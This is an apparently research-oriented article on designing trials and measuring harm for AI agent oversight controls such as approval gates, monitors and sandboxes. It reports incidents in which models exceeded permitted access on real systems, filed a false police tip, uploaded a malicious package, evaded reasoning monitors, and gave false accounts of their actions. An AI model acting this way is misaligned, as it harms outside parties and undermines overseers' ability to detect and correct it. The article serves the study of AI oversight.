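These habits change what manual approval means as a baseline. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so a user with such rules who switches from manual approval gets a different reviewer and has more commands reviewed. The experiment with testers gave both reviewers the same commands, so it could not measure any benefit from reviewing commands that a broad rule would otherwise have let through.

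Changing the default is another intervention. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, the change applied automatically to people who had not chosen their own default. Others might see a single prompt offering the switch, and nothing changed for people with a pinned default. If most sessions that start with checks bypassed belong to people who chose that setting, a new default may have little effect on the riskiest sessions.

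Developers describe similar habits in surveys. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, while 22.4% want the agent to ask every time instead of having blanket permission. Most (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so low average attention does not mean they neglect all requests equally. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

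In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among everyone else, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

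Both surveys used convenience samples and self-reports, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. But they give a strong reason to expect that people who keep a gate on differ from those who don't. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between types of work. It is also hard to guess which group would have more accidents, because the people who know most about the dangers are not the ones who review most closely.

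### Whether using agents makes people worse at overseeing them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents for much of this. A user has to pursue a task, approve actions and foresee their consequences at once, while the agent produces plans and commands faster than anyone can read them. Since the agent is usually right, the user gets little practice at noticing failures and gradually loses the skill needed to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat approval as a sign of good work when they train agents, the agents may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that tired people readily accept.

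Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the agent, can see clearly enough what it is doing and have real control over it. An approval prompt gives them a chance to intervene, but often provides none of these three conditions.

This is plausible, though the evidence that using agents causes oversight to decline is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on research into earlier automation and chatbots, and on developers' accounts of their own boredom. The laboratory that Passi and Singh studied tests agents on set tasks and examines the logs afterwards, which is unlike answering prompts all day. To measure a decline, someone would have to follow the same developers for months. Some evidence also suggests that people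 change how they supervise. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that agents take actions rather than returning results for a person to judge, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons why adaptation may be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

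The dispute affects how long a trial should run. If people catch less over months, as they did within sessions in Anthropic's experiment, a two-week trial will make manual approval look better than it is in long-term use. If people learn to supervise in other ways, a short trial could make it look worse. A researcher can allow for both possibilities by running the trial for several months and reporting the effect for each month.

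### Why people who disable a control stay in the comparison

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns developers to start with or without a gate, and 40% of the gate group switch it off. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps those developers in the gate group and counts their accidents there, rather than excluding them for not using the gate. In estimand terminology, this is the "treatment policy" strategy, which *Are estimands being correctly used?* describes as estimating the effect whether or not the intercurrent event (here, switching off the gate) occurred.

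Random assignment makes the two groups alike as wholes, apart from chance differences. But the people who keep the gate on may differ from the whole comparison group, because that group includes everyone who would have switched the gate off.

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for heart disease, illustrates the problem. About a third of patients took less than 80% of their medication. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that five-year mortality was 20.0% among those assigned the drug clofibrate and 20.9% among those assigned a placebo. Some researchers wondered whether poor adherence had hidden a benefit. But patients who reliably took the placebo also survived better than those who did not, and the placebo is very unlikely to have been the cause. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes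 the same pattern in another trial, where women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the rate of hip fractures. One earlier study linked adherence to a placebo with better outcomes for road and workplace accidents. People who take their pills evidently differ in other ways that protect them.

The same mistake is easy to make with a gate. In this invented example, 60% of developers would keep the gate on, and they have fewer accidents than the rest even without it. The figures are serious losses per 10,000 sessions, and every developer runs the same number of sessions.

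| Situation | Would keep it on (60%) | Would switch it off (40%) | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| Gate has no effect | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| Gate halves losses for those who keep it on | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Gate also drives the others to remove the sandbox | 2.5 | 20 | 9.5 |

An analyst who compares only compliant users with the whole no-gate group finds a 44% reduction when the gate has no effect (5 against 9). With the same method, the analyst finds a 72% reduction in both of the last two situations, although the gate makes outcomes worse overall in one of them. The intention-to-treat differences, which are the effects of giving this gate to these developers, are 0, −1.5 and +0.5.

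If c is the share who keep the gate on, the intention-to-treat effect is

c × (effect on those who keep it) + (1 − c) × (effect on those who switch it off).

When the gate has no effect on people who switch it off, dividing the total by c gives its effect on those who keep it, called the complier average causal effect. In the third row that is −1.5 / 0.6 = −2.5, which is correct. In the last row, the prompts led some people to remove the sandbox, so the same division gives about +0.8, and even the sign is wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the complier effect as a check, which suits gates well.

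An intention-to-treat comparison can also capture a benefit that tests of individual prompts miss. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. If automated review leads fewer people to disable their protections, that reduction is part of its effect, even if its decisions on individual commands are no better than a person's.

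Some statisticians think analysts can usefully adjust for adherence, which intention-to-treat analysis ignores. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, note that others have cited the placebo result as a reason to trust only intention-to-treat analysis. They reanalysed the placebo group using inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to people whose recorded history made their adherence unlikely. The method can remove the bias if the records include the reasons for adherence that also affect the outcome. For a gate, those reasons might include a deadline or a risky migration, which few companies record alongside an agent's logs.

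When the researcher assigns whole teams, a manager may also switch the gate off for everyone on a team. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which extends estimands to such trials, requires researchers to specify how they will handle these group-wide events as well as individual ones. They must also specify how they will weight individuals and groups, since one very large team could otherwise determine the result.

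An intention-to-treat result depends on the share of people who disable the control, so it may not carry over to a company where that share is very different. A company that plans to lock the gate on should test a locked gate, rather than test an unlocked one and exclude the people who disabled it, because developers who can't switch off a gate may approve everything or move to another tool.

### When the control changes during the study

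An AI system can change during a trial, whereas drug trials usually test a fixed compound. A new model, safety filter or configuration can give participants in May a different treatment from participants in March, under the same name. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance, and they class such changes as a problem with little or no precedent in other fields.

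Agent controls change at least as fast. Trajectory Labs tested July versions of Claude Code and Codex. By the time Anthropic published the results in August, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer, which Anthropic acknowledged could change the results. Changes to the agent also affect how much harm a control can prevent. If a new model proposes half as many dangerous deletions, an unchanged gate has less harm to prevent.

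Researchers can freeze the versions of the model and reviewer, for example by using dated snapshots throughout the trial. This gives the clearest answer about one product, but that product may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Freezing also becomes hard to justify if the vendor fixes a serious security flaw halfway through.

If updates continue, the researcher can record the versions of the agent, reviewer and rules in every session and estimate the effect separately for each period. Suppose a reviewer prevents 6 losses per 10,000 sessions for three months and its replacement prevents 2 per 10,000 for the next three. If both periods have the same number of sessions, the overall estimate is 4, which describes neither reviewer. The separate estimates are more informative but less precise, because each uses half the data. The researcher also can't conclude from them that the new reviewer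 is worse, since the agent or the work may have changed at the same time.

The comparison within each period stays fair if both groups receive all other updates at the same time. If, for example, the automated reviewer requires the newest release of the agent while the manual-approval group stays on an older one, any difference in harm could come from the agent rather than the control.

A third possibility is to test the policy "keep this control updated". The treatment is then whatever version the vendor currently supplies, and the average over six months measures the policy's effect. This fits a company that subscribes to a hosted agent and can't choose its version. The result predicts the next six months only if future updates resemble those in the trial, so the company still needs the version records to see when that is no longer true.

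## Measuring harm when the control also does the detecting

A monitor that blocks dangerous actions usually also records them, so switching it on changes both how much harm occurs and how much of it the company finds out about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier of this kind that Anthropic uses when testing models. If a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A company that installs something similar will start to receive alerts even if its agents behave as they did before.

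A control that also detects harm can cause detection bias, a false difference in harm that arises when people look harder for harm in one group than in the other. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 serious incidents a year, and the company discovers 20% of them. It then adds a monitor that halves the number of incidents but raises the share discovered to 80%. The company would now discover 40 incidents a year instead of 20, even though the actual number fell from 100 to 50.

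| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 50 |
| Share discovered | 20% | 80% |
| Incidents recorded | 20 | 40 |

The company's records show incidents doubling when they actually halved. In general,

ratio of recorded incidents = ratio of true incidents × ratio of shares discovered,

which here is 0.5 × 4 = 2. When discovery improves fourfold, a monitor has to prevent more than 75% of incidents before the recorded number falls at all.

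### When a control hides harm

A control can also appear to succeed because it makes harm harder to notice. Suppose a company replaces manual approval with an automated reviewer, and 100 incidents occur each year under both. Developers noticed 60 of them when they had to approve each command, but they notice only 30 now that they leave the agent running while they do something else. If the company counts only the incidents developers notice, it will wrongly conclude that the reviewer halved the harm.

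Manual approval and blocking rules can hide harm too. A developer who approved a harmful deletion may not want to report it, since the loss would look like their fault. A rule that blocks the obvious form of a command may lead the agent to put the same command in a script, and nobody may notice the effects until much later.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that AI systems can weaken the human and institutional checks that would have caught their errors. It is a perspective paper with no new data, so it can't show how often this happens. But in at least one documented case, a company that counted incidents by its monitors' alerts would have missed a serious one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude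 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later checked the transcript with new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the activity as harmless.

### Deciding in advance what counts

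Researchers should define harm before the study starts, because otherwise they will settle borderline cases after seeing which group they fall in. Defining harm by its consequences is safer than defining it by what the agent was trying to do. In July, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour misaligned. The consequences for the outside systems were the same under both interpretations.

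Severity matters because ten deleted scratch files are not worse than one lost customer database. Among the reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* for which the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from and 29% took substantial effort. Another 17% involved partial permanent loss, and 23% total loss. A scale for a coding agent could build on these distinctions and add harm to outsiders:

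| Grade | Loss to the company | Loss to people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Less than an hour of work to restore | Someone has to discard a false form or message |
| 2, moderate | An hour to a day of lost work | Customers lose service for less than an hour |
| 3, serious | More than a day of lost work, or permanent loss of some data | Customers lose service for longer, or someone acts on false information |
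| 4, severe | Permanent loss of a main database | Private data leaks, or the agent damages another organisation's systems |

A leak is severe even if the company fixes it within minutes, because the company cannot make the information secret again. A blocked command is not rated on this severity scale, since it is at most a surrogate outcome.

The harm that a control causes should be measured on the same scale as the harm it is meant to reduce. In 41 of the 290 reports in the file study, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. For instance, it blocked legitimate test runs and software builds or left files inside it exposed. Incident records rarely include work that a control has stalled, so researchers have to measure separately how long agents wait for approval, how many tasks people abandon after a refusal, and how much unfinished work is lost when a control ends a session.

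A gate that adds one minute to each of 10,000 sessions causes about 167 hours of delay. If it also prevents two 30-hour outages, the delay exceeds the 60 hours of outage prevented, but an hour in which a developer waits is usually much less serious than an hour in which customers can't reach their bookings. The researcher should therefore report delay and outage separately. Anyone who wants to combine them into a single score should set the weights before the study.

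### Searching every group in the same way

To count harm fairly, researchers need a way of finding it that works equally well with and without the control. A monitor's own alerts don't meet this requirement, because the comparison group has no monitor.

Random audits keep the search for harm equal across groups with and without the monitor. The researcher draws sessions at random from every group and examines each one to the same depth, whether or not the monitor flagged it. Auditing only flagged sessions would concentrate the search in the group with the monitor.

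Another option is to use system backups. A script can compare each night's copy of a database with the previous one and list any tables that disappeared without a matching request. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, call such a comparison "hard evidence" because a fixed procedure can check it without relying on the model's own account. That account is often of no use. Among the reports in the file study that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Backups don't reveal leaks, however, because copying a table leaves the original intact.

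Complaints from customers and other outsiders can reveal some harms that backups miss, but only if the people affected notice the harm and trace it to the company.

With two such methods, a researcher can also estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose backups reveal 40 incidents, customers report 25, and 10 appear in both lists. Customers therefore reported a quarter of the incidents the backups revealed. If they also reported a quarter of all incidents, the total is 25 / 0.25 = 100, of which the two methods together found 55. This technique, called capture–recapture, assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Large outages tend to appear on both, which makes the estimated total too low. The researcher should estimate the total separately for each group to see whether the control changed the share of incidents that people discover.

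Anthropic's experience shows how much an incident count depends on the search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

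Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is also consistent with a search that finds only 40% of incidents (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like.

### Harm that surfaces late and elsewhere

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

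Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests.

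Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. On the scale above, the false tip would be grade 1, though it would have been grade 3 if detectives had spent time on it. But it would not have appeared in most companies' records at any grade, because Anthropic lost no data, there was no customer to complain, and the recipient did not notice. A trial that counts only the deploying company's losses would record no harm from an agent that sends false tips.

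Researchers can count such harm by searching every group's logs for actions that reached outsiders, such as submitted forms, sent messages and changes to other organisations' systems. They can then ask a random sample of the recipients what happened next. Asking them may embarrass the company, which is a good reason to commit to it before the study.

Late discovery creates a further bias if the control speeds it up. Suppose 50 incidents occur in each group, so the monitor prevents nothing, but it helps the company find them sooner:

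| Time since the session | Found without the monitor | Found with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 45 |
| 180 days | 45 | 48 |

Researchers who stop counting after 30 days would conclude that the monitor tripled the harm. They should follow every session for the same length of time, long enough to include incidents that are slow to surface, and date each incident by when it happened, not when someone found it. Even 180 days would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, which took until August to find.

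Some harm goes undetected. Among the file study's cases with information on when users noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware (the figures are rounded). Security researchers supplied the cases in that last group, most of which involved silent theft of credentials. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, because users can't report a theft they never noticed.

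### Grading without knowing the group

Graders have to decide whether each event was harmful and how severe it was. If they know that an automated reviewer allowed a deletion, they may assume that the deletion was probably fine, or, if they dislike the reviewer, that it was probably harmful. To prevent this, an assistant or a script should remove every sign of the control, including approval prompts, refusals, alerts and version names, before the graders see the case.

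It is hard to hide from graders which group a transcript came from, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Graders can instead work from a short file that describes which data changed, what customers reported and how long the repair took. Afterwards the researcher can ask them to guess which group each case came from. If they guess much better than chance, the files still reveal the group.

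The agent's reasoning should stay out of the file as well. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the model's incident, without the preceding context. These instances were much more likely to read the outputs as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the incident. A person who reads the agent's explanation first could be misled as the original model was.

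Two people should grade each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements, especially since Turan found only moderate agreement on risk among reviewers of agent actions. If there are thousands of sessions, a model can do some of the grading. It should not be the same model that acts as the monitor, because any kind of harm that model fails to recognise would be neither prevented nor counted.

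### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even careful graders make errors, and a researcher who knows how often they do so can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that the grader marks as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that the grader marks as harmless. The observed rate of harm combines harmful sessions that the grader caught with harmless ones marked by mistake:

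observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The example that opened this section had no false positives, so specificity was 1 and the formula just divides the number of detected incidents by sensitivity. That gives 20 / 0.2 = 100 incidents without the monitor and 40 / 0.8 = 50 with it, which are the true numbers. The correction works only because it uses a separate sensitivity for each group. Using a single average for both would have left the bias in place.

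False positives are a bigger problem when harm is rare. Suppose a control halves harmful sessions from 10 to 5 per 10,000, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity in both groups.

| Per 10,000 sessions | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful sessions the grader marks | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harmless sessions the grader marks by mistake | 99.9 | 99.95 |
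| Total marked | 108.9 | 104.45 |

A control that halves the harm appears to reduce it by 4%, because more than nine in ten of the marked sessions are harmless. With 10,000 sessions in each group, the expected difference between the groups' totals of marked sessions is about 4, while chance typically moves that difference by about 15.

The formula recovers the true rates from these averages only if the researcher knows the specificity almost exactly. In the group without the control, the true rate is 10 per 10,000. If the researcher believes the specificity is 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate is 21 per 10,000. If they believe it is 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require carefully checking about 38,000 harmless sessions, more than the study contains.

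Having experts review only the sessions the grader marked takes much less work. There are about 213 of them across the two groups, and the second review should remove nearly all the false positives. The researcher then needs to know how many harmful sessions the grader missed. A good test is to take incidents that came to light through backups or customers and check how many the grader had marked, separately for each group. This is more informative than a random sample of unmarked sessions, since only about one in 10,000 of those is harmful. However, the known incidents may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody reported, in which case the test will overstate sensitivity.

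### Numerators without denominators

Collections of publicly reported incidents are the most accessible evidence of what goes wrong with agents. Ng and colleagues gathered 52 incidents involving agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. The file study is larger, with 290 reports, but only 158 of them describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it had any effect.

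Neither collection can show how often harm happens, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The file study includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, which doesn't mean that Claude Code is more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = sessions × harm per session × share of harms that someone reports publicly

A product could have more reports because more people use it, or because its users are more likely to complain in public. The second possibility matters here because 205 of the 290 reports came from issues filed on the code-hosting site GitHub.

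Without session counts, these collections also can't show whether a control works. Suppose there were 100 reported accidents in 10,000 sessions, and a sandbox was on in 60 of the accidents. If the sandbox was on in 9,000 of the sessions, the accident rate was 0.7% with it and 4% without it, so it looks very protective. If it was on in only 3,000, the rates were 2% with it and 0.6% without it, so it looks harmful. Session counts would make the comparison possible, though confounding could still distort it.

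Tests with a fixed number of runs have a known denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The exercise deliberately gave the model internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary use. But repeating the runs with the safeguards on would give an estimate of their effect in that exercise.

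### What "this control would have prevented it" can establish

Incident collections often also judge which controls would have helped. Ng and colleagues coded 40 of their 52 incidents as fully preventable by a working layer of protection, such as a permission gate, a sandbox or an output filter, 11 as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the model's own goals. They offer this as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident.

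That caution is warranted because the coding assumes much of what a trial would have to test. The coders assume that the control works, and they already know which action turned out to be harmful. A permission gate could have stopped many of these incidents if someone had refused the action, but Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. The coding also leaves out the legitimate work that the same control would have blocked. In some cases, people disagree about the cause. Ng and colleagues mention a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business. According to press reports, it followed an attempt by the company's Kiro agent to delete and recreate an environment, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls instead of AI.

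Running a control on the record of a real incident is more informative than imagining what the control would have done. Anthropic tested its controls this way on its three main cybersecurity incidents and found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. This shows that the controls could recognise at least some of the dangerous actions, which was not obvious beforehand, since another monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident. The test gives almost no idea of a general catch rate, because blocking two out of three is consistent with a rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. It also doesn't show what the models would have tried after being blocked.

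The claim is strongest when a control would have made the harm physically impossible. In all four incidents, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and this is almost certainly right. But isolation was already the intended control, so an estimate of how much harm it prevents in practice has to include environments where it is misconfigured.

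## Randomised trials and contamination between groups

Sessions with a control may have been safer or riskier to begin with, so even a perfect count of harm doesn't show what the control changed. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the control at random. If a company draws lots to choose which 200 of its 400 developers work with an approval gate, careful developers, hurried ones and those who handle live databases are equally likely to be in either group. Averaged over all possible draws, the two groups would suffer the same harm without the gate, even if developers differ in ways that nobody recorded. The source of confounding, E[Y(0) | control] − E[Y(0) | no control], is therefore zero, where Y(0) is the harm without the gate.

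A single draw can still produce unbalanced groups. If 12 of the 400 developers run database migrations, at least nine of them will land in the same group about one time in seven. The margin of error accounts for this imbalance, but the company can also prevent it by drawing lots separately among the 12 and among the other 388.

A randomised trial can still become biased after the groups are assigned. Researchers may look harder for harm in one group, or the comparison group may be exposed to the oversight control or its effects, which is called contamination. The amount of contamination depends largely on what the researchers randomise.

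### Actions, sessions, users, teams or companies

| What chance assigns | How contamination happens |
|---|---|
| Single actions | A refusal changes what the agent does next, and a developer may read a missing prompt as a sign of safety |
| Sessions | Habits, the agent's memory and the state of the repository carry over to the next session |
| Users | Colleagues share repositories and permission settings, and one reviewer may serve both groups |
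| Teams | Teams share databases and access tokens, and people move between them |
| Companies | Staff read about the control elsewhere, and a vendor changes the product for everyone |

Randomising single actions gives the most data but the least useful answer, because reviewing one action affects later ones. If the gate refuses a deletion at the twelfth step, the refusal influences every later step, including those randomly assigned to no review. Developers may also assume that an action has no problem because it wasn't reviewed. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, a protocol for a trial of computer alerts to family doctors, rejects randomising by patient partly for this reason. A doctor who had seen an alert about one patient might assume that the next patient had no problem because no alert appeared.

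Randomising by session keeps each piece of work under one condition, but each developer still works under both. A developer who learns from the gate to tell the agent "don't touch the live database" will probably keep saying it when the gate is off. An agent that stores notes between sessions can carry the same lesson over. Damage can also persist between sessions. If an ungated session corrupts a configuration file and a later gated session fails because of it, the trial may record the loss under the gated condition.

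Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, showed this kind of carry-over with pairs of agent runs on a shared service. The first run requested a change to a stored value, which the service applied after a set delay. The second run started a fresh task on the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the first run's change altered the second run's score. The change altered no scores when the two runs stored their values separately, or when the researchers waited for the change to finish, restored the original value and checked it. The researchers chose the delays, so 150 in 200 is not an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. But they cite a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that one agent left behind instructions and files, which later test runs found and used.

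A company can't restore its live database before every session, but it can use Casheekar and Tangirala's other remedy and treat connected runs as one unit. This turned their 400 runs into 200 pairs. For a coding agent, it means assigning all sessions in the same repository to the same group.

Randomising users removes the carry-over between one person's sessions but not between colleagues, who may share a project file of permission rules or rely on the same security engineer to review risky requests. An engineer who learns from the gated group what dangerous requests look like will also spot them in the other group. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a hospital trial that assigned alerts by patient, in which 25 of the 249 doctors and other providers treated patients from both groups.

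Whole teams are easier to keep apart, and whole companies easier still, but there are fewer of them and they differ more from one another. A Dutch trial of ways to prevent surgical infections uses a compromise. Under its protocol, *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, each hospital is randomly assigned a form of care for each day, and every patient treated there that day gets it. A company could similarly decide at random each morning whether to switch a gate on or off for a whole team. Colleagues would then work under the same rules on any given day, but their habits and their repository would still carry over to the next.

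### How much contamination costs

Contamination usually makes a control look weaker than it is. So does incomplete use, because an intention-to-treat analysis counts people in their assigned group whether or not they use the control. In the simplest case,

measured effect = true effect × (use in the assigned group − use in the comparison group).

Suppose serious losses occur in 20 of every 10,000 sessions without a gate, and the gate halves that rate. Some developers in the group assigned the gate switch it off, so it is active in 70% of that group's sessions. Some developers in the comparison group copy a colleague's settings, so it is active in 20% of their group's sessions.

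| | Sessions with the gate active | Serious losses per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No gate anywhere | 0% | 20 |
| Comparison group | 20% | 18 |
| Assigned group | 70% | 13 |
| Gate everywhere | 100% | 10 |

The true effect is 10 fewer losses, but the trial measures 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5, which is 25% of the baseline rate instead of 50%. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many sessions, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In general, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / (difference in use)².

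Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021) derive the comparison-group part of this formula in *Contamination*. If a share w of the comparison group receives the treatment, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − w) times its true size and the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − w)². In one of their examples, a trial that needs 1,568 people per group without contamination needs 2,450 if 20% of the comparison group receives the treatment, and 6,272 if half does.

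The formula assumes that use of the control is unrelated to risk. Suppose instead that a fifth of sessions are migrations, with 60 serious losses per 10,000 without the gate, and the rest are ordinary sessions, with 10. The average is still 20, and the gate still halves losses wherever it is active, but developers in both groups always switch it off for migrations. With the gate active in the same 70% and 20% of sessions, the rates are now 16.5 and 19, a difference of 2.5 instead of the 5 given by the formula. Dividing 2.5 by the 0.5 difference in use gives 5, the correct effect for the ordinary sessions where assignment changed whether the gate was active. Gating every session would prevent 10 losses per 10,000, so an analyst who takes 5 as the effect of doing so will underestimate it by half.

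Contamination can also make an oversight control look more effective than it is. When the gate blocks a deletion, the developer may ask an ungated colleague to run it, and any resulting loss is counted in the comparison group. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* warns that uneven contamination can shrink or exaggerate an effect, and that a larger sample can't correct this.

Researchers can check their results for signs of contamination. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* describes a trial of alerts about drugs that can worsen kidney injury. Doctors could have learned from the alerts to stop these drugs, then done the same for patients in the comparison group. If so, the difference between the groups should have narrowed over time, or as doctors saw more alerts. The researchers found no clear sign of either, but this is only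 mildly reassuring because such checks easily miss a moderate change. The same checks would work in a trial of a gate on AI agents.

### Assigning whole teams

A cluster trial assigns oversight controls to whole groups, such as teams. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* calls the design necessary when a treatment is delivered to the whole cluster. A gate would be delivered this way if its settings were in a repository that everyone on the team uses.

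The price is a larger sample. People on the same team use the same code, deadlines and backups, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and a tenth developer from one team adds less information than a developer from a new team. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if team members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With m observations per team, a cluster trial needs more observations than an individually randomised trial by a factor called the design effect:

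design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.05, teams of 10 give a design effect of 1.45 and teams of 50 give 3.45. Clustering does not reduce the effective sample size when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1 each team counts as a single observation.

Even a tiny ρ matters if the observations are sessions, because a team may run thousands of them. Suppose the average rate of serious loss is 20 per 10,000 sessions and a typical team's underlying rate is 10 above or below that. Then ρ is only about 0.0005, but the design effect is 1.5 with 1,000 sessions per team and 6 with 10,000. Recruiting more teams therefore helps much more than collecting more sessions from the same teams. Sessions also cluster within users, so a trial that randomises users and counts sessions needs the same correction.

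Whether teams are worth the price depends on how much contamination they prevent. In the gate example, assigning individual developers multiplied the required sample by four. Suppose that assigning teams removes all the contamination but leaves use in the assigned group at 70%, and that each developer contributes one outcome, such as hours of work lost over six months. The multiplier is then the design effect divided by 0.7²:

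| Design | Sample, relative to full use and no contamination |
|---|---|
| Individual developers, 20% contamination | 4.0 |
| Teams of 10, ρ = 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Teams of 20, ρ = 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Teams of 50, ρ = 0.05 | 7.0 |

Small teams are a better choice than large ones here. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, gave a simpler rule, that cluster trials need fewer people than individually randomised trials only when contamination exceeds 30%. Hemming and colleagues' calculation shows that this threshold depends heavily on cluster size. With an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.05, it is about 17% for clusters of 10 and about 80% for clusters of 500.

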